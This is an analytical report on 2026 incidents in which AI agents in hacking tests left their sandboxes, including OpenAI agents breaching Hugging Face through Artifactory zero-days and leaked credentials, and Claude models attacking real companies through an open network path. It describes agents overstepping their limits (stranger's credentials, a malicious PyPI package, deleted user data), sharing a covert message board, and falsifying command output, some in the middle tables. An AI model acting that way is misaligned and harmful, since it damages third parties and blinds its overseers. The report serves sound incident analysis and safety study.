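# When an AI agent breaks its bounds: operator mistakes, new vulnerabilities, and whether the difference should matter

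## What counts as a misconfiguration, a known flaw and a zero-day?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps and without a person approving each one. Its operator is whoever sets up and runs the environment it works in, whether a laboratory, a contractor that tests models, or a customer. Operators commonly keep agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to cut them off from other systems and usually from the internet. During 2026, agents built on several companies' models went beyond the bounds of their tests and into other organisations' computers. Some did so because someone had got a setting wrong, and others exploited a software flaw that the software's maker did not know about. Security engineers regard these as different kinds of failure, and the companies have relied on the difference when explaining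 how serious an incident was. Whether it should matter that much depends partly on what "misconfiguration", "known flaw" and "zero-day" mean, and those meanings are less settled than they sound.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to make a system do what its security policy forbids. An exploit is the method or code for doing so. When a program's maker learns of a flaw, it normally writes a patch, a corrected version that each operator has to install. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that programs use in place of a password). An agent with a valid credential doesn't need an exploit to get in, because the system is designed to admit whoever presents one.

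Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests of hacking skill. These tests are usually capture-the-flag exercises, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The model gets a fictional scenario, learns that a piece of secret information (the "flag") is on another machine, and must break in and retrieve it by whatever method it can find.

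Laboratories run these exercises with some of their protections switched off, mainly classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking work. If a classifier stops a model at its first command, the model will score badly, and the score will reveal little about what the model could do for someone who had found a way round the classifier. OpenAI explains in the technical report on its Hugging Face incident that it leaves the classifiers out to estimate a model's maximal ability, then uses the result to design safeguards for release. The models in Anthropic's three incidents ran without classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring, but they had been through their normal safety training.

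This arrangement depends heavily on the sandbox, which is itself made of software and settings. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that an agent that is good at finding weaknesses may find them in the test itself, and that "it can be easier to exploit the benchmark than to solve it." Suppose the task is to find a subtle flaw in a carefully audited cryptographic library, and the test runs on an average Linux machine. Escaping the sandbox and reading the answer may be easier than finding the flaw. They conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it.

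### The o1-preview test of 2024

An early and fairly harmless example comes from OpenAI's system card for o1, which describes the company's testing of that model family. In 2024 OpenAI gave o1-preview a capture-the-flag exercise whose target ran in a container, a sealed-off compartment on a shared computer, but the target failed to start. According to the card, as retold in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), the model scanned the network, found that a misconfiguration had exposed the service that manages containers on the host machine, and used that service to start containers and read protected files. The news site ZME Science adds that the model located the broken target, tried and failed to diagnose the fault, and then launched a new copy of the target with an altered start-up command that displayed the flag.

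The container service did what its makers built it to do for anyone who can reach it, and whoever set up the test machine had let the model reach it. No bug in the service mattered here. It is also hard to say when troubleshooting became hacking, since scanning the network is a sensible response when a machine fails to answer. Marchand and colleagues call the behaviour dual-use because the awareness of its surroundings that makes an agent useful also makes escape possible. Far larger incidents followed in 2026, when agents reached the live systems of other organisations.

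### Five kinds of weakness

The exposed container service is one of five kinds of weakness that recur in these incidents. An attack chain, the series of steps that takes an agent from where it was put to where it ends up, often combines several. The examples below are all from 2026.

| Weakness | Example | Was it new? | Who could have removed it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A path left open | Test machines that were supposed to be offline had live internet access (Anthropic) | No | The operator |
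| A weak, shared or leaked credential | An agent found 14 users' credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, in a public dataset (OpenAI) | No | The account holders, or the platform by cancelling the credentials |
| A permitted service used in an unintended way | Agents with access to a store of software packages left one another messages in it (OpenAI) | The use was new, the access was not | The operator, by narrowing what the service allowed |
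| A published flaw left unpatched | Agents adapted a public exploit for a recently published flaw in Linux (OpenAI) | No | The operator, once a patch was available |
| A flaw nobody knew | Agents turned ordinary access to the package store into an administrator's through an unreported bug (OpenAI) | Yes | The software's maker; the operator could only fence the program off or do without it |

A misconfiguration, in the ordinary sense, is a setting, permission or connection that leaves a system more open than its operator intended, even though the software works as designed. Examples include an open path and a credential with wider powers than anyone meant to grant. The messages in the package store don't fit this definition well. OpenAI deliberately gave its agents shared credentials for the store so that they could fetch software. It did not foresee that the agents would also build a message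 board there, which they did without exploiting any vulnerability.

The last two columns cover separate questions, whether the weakness was new and who could have removed it. Arguments about these incidents tend to treat these as one question, probably because the answers match in two cases. An open path is a familiar weakness that the operator can close, and an unknown flaw is a new one that the operator cannot repair. But a leaked password is also a familiar weakness, and the operator of a test can do nothing about one that belongs to a stranger. An operator also has some control over an unknown flaw, because it decides whether agents can reach the program that contains it. OpenAI eventually removed the package store from its research environment altogether.

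Credentials also complicate the sorting. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) compares the year's incidents and separates escapes made possible by an exploit from exposures made possible by a misconfiguration. He puts Google's Gemini in the second group. In a test that was supposed to be closed off from the internet, Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations, once with a guessed password and twice with credentials it found in public repositories. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, though only after it had got in. Raftari adds that finding a credential does not give anyone the authority to use it. The misconfiguration explains how Gemini could reach those systems, but not the login. Getting out of a sandbox and getting into somebody else's computer are separate steps, and a single label for the incident describes only one of them.

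### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no single definition of *vulnerability*. Its glossary, which collects definitions from NIST publications, lists eighteen, some nearly identical. Most cover weaknesses in "system security procedures" and "internal controls" as well as in the system itself, so a forgotten setting or a careless routine counts as a vulnerability. A few cover only software; one of these defines a vulnerability as "an error, flaw, or mistake in computer software" that causes unintended behaviour.

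Two of the definitions in NIST's entry for *misconfiguration* treat it as a cause of vulnerabilities, something that "may lead to" them. According to a note on another definition, NIST generally counts configuration problems as vulnerabilities, but one of its programmes, which validates security products, reserves "vulnerability" for software flaws. So "the agent exploited a vulnerability" may be true of every row in the table or only the bottom two, depending on which definition the writer is using.

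### Insecure factory settings

The CVE Program, which catalogues publicly disclosed flaws internationally and gives each one a CVE number, has to separate misconfigurations from vulnerabilities in practice. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the organisations that assign the numbers should treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability. This applies especially when the default produces surprising or poorly documented behaviour, or gives an attacker direct access. They may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. They should not treat an authorised user's commonly understood change from the default as a vulnerability.

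A database that accepts connections without a password has a vulnerability if it shipped that way, and it should get a CVE number. If it shipped locked and an administrator unlocked it, that is a misconfiguration and gets no CVE number. An agent scanning the network can't distinguish the two cases. It is also common for a product to ship open with a manual that advises setting a password, which the operator never does. The vendor chose the insecure default and the operator left it in place, so either could have prevented the exposure. According to the CVE rules, decisions about defaults are complicated and more likely than others to end in dispute.

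Specialists also miss insecure defaults. Marchand and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, built 18 tasks to measure whether models can break out of containers. Each task had one deliberate weakness, and the container ran inside a second sandbox. During development, the models found four ways out that the designers had not planned. Two used default login credentials left on the surrounding virtual machine. The team then disabled password logins and replaced the default keys. The credentials were both an insecure default from the supplier and an oversight by the team.

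### New to whom?

NIST's entry for *Zero-Day Attack* defines it as an attack on a "previously unknown" vulnerability, without specifying who did not know. Two papers by Anthropic researchers define a zero-day more specifically, but in different ways. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, while *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a bug that was not previously known to exist. A flaw that a criminal gang has been secretly using for a year is a zero-day by the first definition but not by the second. The first definition is more useful for sorting incidents, because whether the maintainers knew about a flaw determines whether the operator could have had a patch to install.

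Once a flaw is public it becomes an N-day, and the time between the release of a patch and its installation is the patch gap. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. Xiao and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, since a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. A flaw's category therefore depends on the date, and it can change from zero-day to known vulnerability overnight even though the program on an operator's machine hasn't changed.

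The term "zero-day" can also refer to what an agent has been told about a flaw. *CVE-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents can attack web applications, has a "zero-day" setting in which the agent gets no description of the flaw. Every flaw comes from a public US government database, however, so the agent may have come across it in training. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed names and other identifying marks from software with published flaws, so that agents could not recognise it. The best of six agent systems then found 23.11 per cent of the flaws. When the software was recognisable, agents drew on concrete prior knowledge of it in 31.3 per cent of cases. Restoring the identifying marks raised the discovery rate by 19.58 percentage points, but this figure comes from a selected group of flaws and is not a general rate.

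Models also rediscover published flaws from source code. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten families of models, none at the frontier, on the code of programs containing 95 published flaws that AI tools had originally discovered. Six of the families found at least 50. The flaws were already public whether a model found them by reading the code or by remembering an advisory, but some may have been new to the model.

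The best argument for treating novelty as special comes from Carlini and colleagues, who moved to hunting unknown bugs because scores on known ones might reflect memory, whereas "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine." This reasoning is sound for bugs that nobody had found, but a little weaker for bugs that only the maintainers had missed, since someone else may have written about them. It also concerns only what an observer can infer about the model's skill. An agent that breaks into an unpatched machine using a published flaw it remembers has still broken in, just as it would have with a flaw it discovered.

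### What hangs on the difference

The distinction between a misconfiguration and a zero-day might matter for three purposes, though not necessarily equally. Investigators have to decide what to record about how an agent got through. Someone has to apportion blame among the model's developer, the operator and the maker of the software. Developers and governments also set risk thresholds, which are stated findings or events that require a developer to add safeguards, pause or report.

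One view is that only a new exploit shows that a model is dangerous. Finding an unknown flaw takes rare skill, whereas using access that an operator left open takes neither skill nor effort. An agent that finds such a flaw might also escape an operator who had configured everything correctly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reasoned along these lines in public. When a model attacked a real website during a contractor's test, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that the incident "did not involve a sophisticated sandbox escape or a zero-day". Anthropic contrasted the open path in its own incidents with the novel vulnerability in OpenAI's, and judged its own "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. The harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools. Anthropic did allow that the distinction is not perfectly sharp.

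The other answer is that an agent bent on finishing its task takes whatever way out is available, so the kind of weakness it uses reflects its circumstances more than the agent itself. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, calls the two routes different classes of failure but draws the same lesson from both, that organisations must control what an agent can reach and with what permissions. Anthropic moved some way towards this view within a month. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and also to two problems in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either problem could appear whether the path had been left open or the agent had forced it.

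An incident mixes together a model's capability (what it can do if it tries), its propensity (how often it does something in given circumstances when it is able to) and its opportunity (whether its surroundings offer a way). People who hold the first of the two answers are mostly thinking about capability, and those who hold the second about propensity. When a path is already open, the model doesn't have to create the opportunity, so the incident is poor evidence about capability and incomplete evidence about propensity. Anthropic correctly remarks that its models already had internet access and did not have to break out of anything, whatever their inclinations. This also means that nobody saw what they would have done if the path had been closed.

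## How did OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face, and which steps needed a new vulnerability?

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent is told to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. The agents had no direct internet connection, but between 8 and 13 July they got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI at first called this an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and attributed the escape to a zero-day in another company's software. OpenAI's later technical report describes a longer sequence that began in May, and many of its steps needed no new flaw.

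The software was Artifactory, the package store from the earlier examples, made by the company JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, which fetched packages from the internet when agents asked for them. Artifactory was therefore one of the few systems agents could reach that also had internet access.

### A message board and some borrowed tokens

The trouble started in training, before any hacking test. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which needed files on Google Drive that the agent could not open. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch them through server-side request forgery (getting a server to send a network request that the attacker cannot send directly). The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. On 12 May another agent, missing a different file, left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes the next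 day began adding their own, using the Artifactory login they all shared.

One agent in the same experiment had permission to use the internet. On 13 May it searched Hugging Face for the missing file and used a stranger's access token that someone had already exposed publicly. This was eight weeks before the attack, and the agent needed neither a zero-day nor an escape. On 26 May other agents with permitted web access found six such tokens, created a repository with them and set up a relay on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode with the July intrusion.

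Also on 26 May, request forgery through Artifactory finally worked, and agents that were supposed to be offline reached the internet. OpenAI doesn't say whether that flaw was already known. A team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access at about this time, but OpenAI doesn't report any follow-up action.

### Two decisions to carry on

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a flaw in the way Artifactory renewed login tokens and used it to turn the shared login into an administrator login. OpenAI describes the flaw as novel. The agents created administrator accounts for themselves and installed add-ons that let them run commands on Artifactory.

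A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued for another week, until the volume of the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. The people investigating the outage then found the unauthorised accounts and add-ons.

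OpenAI took the damaged copy offline and built a new one. It withdrew the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable part of Artifactory and restricted the requests agents could make. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

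Both decisions were operator mistakes, but the first is much harder to defend. By 27 June the responders knew that agents had left their task and knew which service they were abusing. By 7 July OpenAI had closed the one hole it knew about and had some evidence that the fix worked. Still, the agents had just shown they could find an unknown flaw in Artifactory, and OpenAI gave tens of thousands more agents access to the same program. OpenAI also concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and the responders had seen it in June.

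### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Within a day of the restart, an agent had reached a public bug-tracking site. That afternoon, agents rebuilt the message board in a new way, by creating folders in Artifactory and writing their messages in the folder names. On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, by means that OpenAI does not describe. The second then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls refused the connection. The agent got around the controls by going through Artifactory, using another previously unknown flaw.

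Once online, the agents began using other people's servers and accounts. A customer of the cloud company Modal was hosting an application for CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym, and the application required no login. Agents exploited it to take over the customer's container, which they used as a base for further attacks. They did not breach Modal's own platform. Agents also found a leaked credential in a public archive of pasted text. It gave them access to an account at a storage service, which OpenAI does not name, and they kept stolen credentials and attack files there. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of the 14 Hugging Face users and posted them to the message board.

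Those credentials let the agents upload data as ordinary users. The break-in itself began on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a dataset designed so that the Hugging Face server processing it would return the server's own files, including credentials for the live system. About eleven and a half hours later, an agent used another weakness in the same service to run commands on the server. From then on, the agents relied mostly on credentials and permissions they found on the machines they had taken over. They used these to reach cloud accounts, code repositories, the company's private network and its messaging platform. They ran code on 41 live servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

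Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face because agents later broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. These later break-ins played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 19 July, agents used the published Linux flaw to take control of a machine running Artifactory. In a separate run, agents using a related model found the secret key Artifactory uses to sign its login tokens. Earlier agents had stolen the key on 13 July and left it in a part of the store that anyone could read. The new agents used it to make themselves administrators. By that afternoon, agents had read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security tools. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym in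 response to an alert, and on 20 July it recognised that the credentials its agents had collected were the ones Hugging Face had lost.

### Sorting the steps

The table sorts these events into the five kinds of weakness set out earlier and marks which steps were part of the July route to Hugging Face. The operator's decisions have their own rows because they are not weaknesses in a system, though they mattered as much as some of the weaknesses did.

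| Date | Step | Kind of weakness | New flaw? | On the July route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to 6 July | Agents share one Artifactory login | Shared credential | No | No; OpenAI had withdrawn it |
| From 12 May, and again from 8 July | Agents build a message board | Permitted service used in an unintended way | No | Yes |
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory | Software flaw | Not stated | No |
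| 26 June | Agents turn the shared login into an administrator's | Flaw nobody knew | Yes | No; OpenAI had blocked it |
| 27 June | Staff let the run continue after an alert | Operator's decision | – | Indirectly |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations | Operator's decision | – | Yes |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory again | Flaw nobody knew | Yes | Yes |
| 9 July | Agents take over the virtual machine around the sandbox | Not stated | Not stated | Possibly |
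| 9 July | Agents take over a customer's application on Modal | Path left open, then a weakness in the application | Not stated | Yes |
| 9 July | Agents store files in a stranger's account | Leaked credential | No | Yes |
| 10 July | Agents log in as Hugging Face users | Leaked credential | No | Yes |
| 11 July | Agents read files and run commands on Hugging Face's servers | Flaws in Hugging Face's own systems | Apparently | Yes |
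| 11–13 July | Agents spread through Hugging Face | Credentials and permissions found on the servers | No | Yes |
| 9–13 July | Agents tamper with Artifactory's stored software and steal its signing key | Two flaws nobody knew | Yes | No |
| 19 July | Agents reuse the stolen signing key | Credential left readable | No | No |
| 19 July | Agents take control of a machine under Artifactory | Published flaw left unpatched | No | No |

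Seven technical steps were definitely part of the July route. The agents used new vulnerabilities in two of them, to get out of OpenAI's network and to get into Hugging Face's servers. These were the two steps where they crossed a boundary that someone was actively defending. The takeover of the Modal customer's application might also have used a new vulnerability.

The Hugging Face row doesn't fit the categories neatly. OpenAI writes that the agents discovered these vulnerabilities but doesn't call them zero-days. Hugging Face both wrote and runs the vulnerable service, so it doesn't have to wait for another maker to fix a flaw, as operators usually do.

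### Was Anonymous Access switched on?

More of the incident could be attributed to operator mistakes if Artifactory's Anonymous Access setting was on. This setting lets people use Artifactory without logging in. It is off by default, and JFrog advises against it for live systems. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, the 27 July version fixes several flaws that, chained together, could lead to a critical attack "if Anonymous Access is enabled".

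OpenAI does not state in its technical report whether it had the setting on. There are three clues:

- OpenAI withdrew the shared login on 5 and 6 July, yet agents launched afterwards could still use the store and create folders in it. One of them noted in its reasoning that it could browse Artifactory "without auth".
- On 9 July Artifactory issued agents with anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.
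- The signing key that agents picked up on 19 July lay in what OpenAI calls "anonymously readable" parts of the store.

The tokens are weak evidence by themselves, because JFrog has also disclosed a flaw that let some versions of Artifactory issue an anonymous token even with anonymous access turned off. Taken together, the clues still make it likely that some form of anonymous access was on after the rebuild, though only OpenAI can confirm this. It may have been a side effect of the repair, since agents without a login still needed a way to install packages.

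Whether anonymous access was enabled matters less than it seems to. It was irrelevant in June, because the agents had a valid login and the flaw they used that month worked for any ordinary user. In July, anonymous access would have let agents without a login reach new flaws, but they would still have had to find them. If OpenAI admitted that anonymous access was enabled, the exit from its network would at most count as a zero-day exposed by a bad setting rather than a pure zero-day.

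### Impossible tasks

Many of the agents that went looking for a way out had tasks that could not be done, which may help explain why they looked. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 per cent. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best independent account of the agents' behaviour. It was written by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trace the main message board to a single agent. After hours of work, that agent concluded that its assigned flaw could not yield the flag, because the target program discarded the output that the flaw affected. It then posted a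 request for ideas. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible by the specified route. OpenAI's figure is 22 per cent, perhaps because OpenAI counted a correct answer however the agent had obtained it.

OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its commercial products allow, and agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the board more often. The effect of a larger budget is hard to separate from the effect of an impossible task, because an agent stops when it solves its task, and one that can't solve it keeps going until its budget runs out.

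An impossible task doesn't fully explain the behaviour either, since the agents could always have given up. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage and found that the model tried to probe out-of-bounds systems more often as training went on, and that some of those attempts earned it a reward. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board and the first route to the internet were available. It was an internal research model built for persistence and never meant for release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, with its hacking classifiers off, and OpenAI says its normal production instructions make such behaviour far rarer.

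### What the agents did together

Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent ran the internal research model. The agents developed conventions for assigning work, claiming ownership of shared tools and vetoing one another's plans, and by the end some were signing messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others.

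Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. This figure covers only agents that had already gone outside their task and found the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, most of which never appeared on the board.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags for all their tasks within hours of setting up the board. The agents did not submit them because they had read in the published ExploitGym paper that a scorer would check how each agent got its flag. Many attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked, although OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions. OpenAI was not running the check, so any of these agents could have submitted its calculated flag and received full marks.

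The agents' instructions restricted them to one specified flaw, and in their written reasoning agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, so confusion about the rules does not excuse them. They joined the attack because they thought the board's shared project would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. The attack faded before Hugging Face shut it down. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators, and the investigators don't know why.

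These findings come with real limits on access:

- OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The training episodes in May and the break-ins of 19 July were excluded, as was the question of how the behaviour arose.
- The three had six days at OpenAI and could not run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.
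- They had some 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not catch it lying but cannot rule that out.
- In about 7 per cent of the transcripts agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands. The cases that turned up were all small tests.

The counts of agents are the most reliable findings. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Their claims about motives are less certain because they rely more on machine-made summaries and selected passages. There is stronger evidence that agents knew they were out of scope, since this appears in quoted and paraphrased reasoning from several of them, but nobody has reliably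 estimated what share of the agents knew.

### A feat of discovery or an infrastructure error?

Commentators drew opposite lessons from the incident. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*, stressed that the models had found "a genuine zero-day" before they reached Hugging Face. JFrog, whose software the models had exploited, agreed, and its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) calls AI models "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines". Others saw mainly an infrastructure error, in which OpenAI had left a poorly secured service within reach of agents trained to be persistent.

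There is solid evidence that the agents discovered new vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, they found and used at least four unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product with many corporate users, and JFrog confirms that the flaws OpenAI reported were new to it. There is a small doubt about the June token flaw. JFrog lists a matching advisory, which OpenCVE's *CVE 2026 65616* (2026) shows with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. JFrog fixed this flaw in an earlier maintenance release than most of the others announced on the same day, and the advisory doesn't say when that release came out. If it came out before 26 June, OpenAI was running an outdated copy, but JFrog probably issued it after OpenAI's report of 6 July.

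But the discovery of new vulnerabilities explains only part of the route. Three of the four Artifactory flaws were not on it. OpenAI had blocked one before the attack began, and agents used the other two against OpenAI itself. The discoveries also took a lot of computing; JFrog puts the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU-hours. The agents got into Hugging Face's user accounts with credentials from a public dataset, which the phrase "zero-day incident" does not convey.

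The infrastructure reading accounts for the shared login, the open store, the signing key, the unpatched Linux machine and both decisions to carry on. JFrog makes a similar point when it says that agents turned "an upload credential left behind" into a shared memory. But the reading can't explain what happened on 9 July, when OpenAI's network controls refused the agent's direct attempt to connect and it took a previously unknown flaw to get past them. No setting that OpenAI is known to have got wrong would have let the agent through by itself.

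JFrog presents fast repair as the main lesson and reports that OpenAI was on a "fully patched system less than two days after the first security event", but it doesn't specify which event. If it means the outage of early July, the claim is true only of the flaws known by then, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July through a part of Artifactory that nobody had known to patch. If it means the first forbidden internet access in May, the repair took far longer than two days.

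New vulnerabilities played a small but important part in the "zero-day incident". Without the Artifactory flaw, the July agents would have had to find another way out of OpenAI's network, and without the flaws at Hugging Face, they would have had access to 14 strangers' accounts but not the company's servers. Each of the other weaknesses they used was ordinary, or OpenAI has not said whether it was new. The willingness to use a stranger's credential was not new in July either. An agent had already shown it on 13 May, when it had permission to be online and had not broken out of anything.

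## What did models do when a network path had been left open by mistake?

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to check whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and on the second day it identified three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a model that should have been offline got into the live systems of a real organisation. The models didn't have to find a new flaw to get online, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. They broke into the organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints (parts of a web service that answer requests without requiring a login).

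The tests were capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, one of Anthropic's evaluation contractors. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the internet connection, and neither knew it was there. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing its findings on 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

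In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch of records that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes all four. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records from its wider testing and training, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

### How each model responded

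| Model | How it got online | What it did to outsiders | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The same route as the research model | Took administrator control of a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A direct connection from the test machine | Copied and altered a company's user data | The company's server stopped responding |
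| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials it found inside the exercise | Published a malicious software package and entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Through the exercise's target machines | Broke into a company's application | It recognised a real company |

Anthropic called the way out an "open path", which describes the Opus 4.7 case best. Mythos 5 had to find and use credentials first, and the research model had to go through other machines. Both were doing what a hacking exercise requires, and neither needed a new vulnerability.

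Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and attacked that instead. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, read their chat histories and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, it described the website and its 433 users as real. The model recognised at some point in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it argued that the company must be part of the exercise.

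Mythos 5 came closest to deciding against an attack. A document in its exercise mentioned a Python package that the fictional company's staff would install, but nobody had registered the package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model planned to publish a malicious package under that name. It noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but in the same stretch of reasoning it concluded that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

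The model then took more than a thousand actions to get a PyPI account. It needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one, then settled on a free email provider. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database. The model mistook the scanners for a scripted part of the exercise.

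The test system automatically shut down the research model's target machine after 24 hours, so the model looked for the machine online. It used about 50,000 tokens of reasoning and ran several experiments to work out whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, tried to get into several systems near its original target and succeeded with one. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

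The early Opus 4.6 had broken its own exercise by accidentally giving its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine that it mistook for part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the others and considers it the least worrying of the four, largely because the model kept trying to quit.

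### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In July Anthropic attributed most of this to the set-up. It had told the models in its prompts that they were offline, and it said they had therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they met were simulated. It based this view partly on the contrast with OpenAI's zero-day, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped on its own. By 31 August it was also blaming motivated reasoning and recklessness in the models. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its claims about what the models had believed. It had inferred those beliefs from the models' written reasoning, and it conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims".

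The assessment names two faults. Biased reasoning, its new name for motivated reasoning, means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. Recklessness means continuing to attempt a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still regards the configuration error as the proximate cause and thinks the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal beyond its task, hiding evidence or coordinating with other agents.

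The path was as open in September as in July, but by September Anthropic had looked harder at the models. The kind of weakness that let the models out was therefore a poor guide to whether they had also misbehaved. Anthropic had relied on it and reached a diagnosis that it revised within six weeks.

### Replaying the incidents with edited evidence

Anthropic used a method called resampling to investigate why the models acted as they did without relying on the reasons they gave. Researchers cut off the record of an incident at a chosen point and edit what the model has just seen, for example by adding evidence that a server is real. They then let the model continue from there many times, and another model judges whether it still takes the harmful action. If a replay runs for several turns, a Claude model simulates the outside systems' responses. An edit that makes the harmful action rarer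 has probably removed one of its causes.

By this test, evidence that the internet was real barely affected what Mythos 5 did. When the model was about to commit to the malicious package, such evidence raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way. A line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package there, although in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

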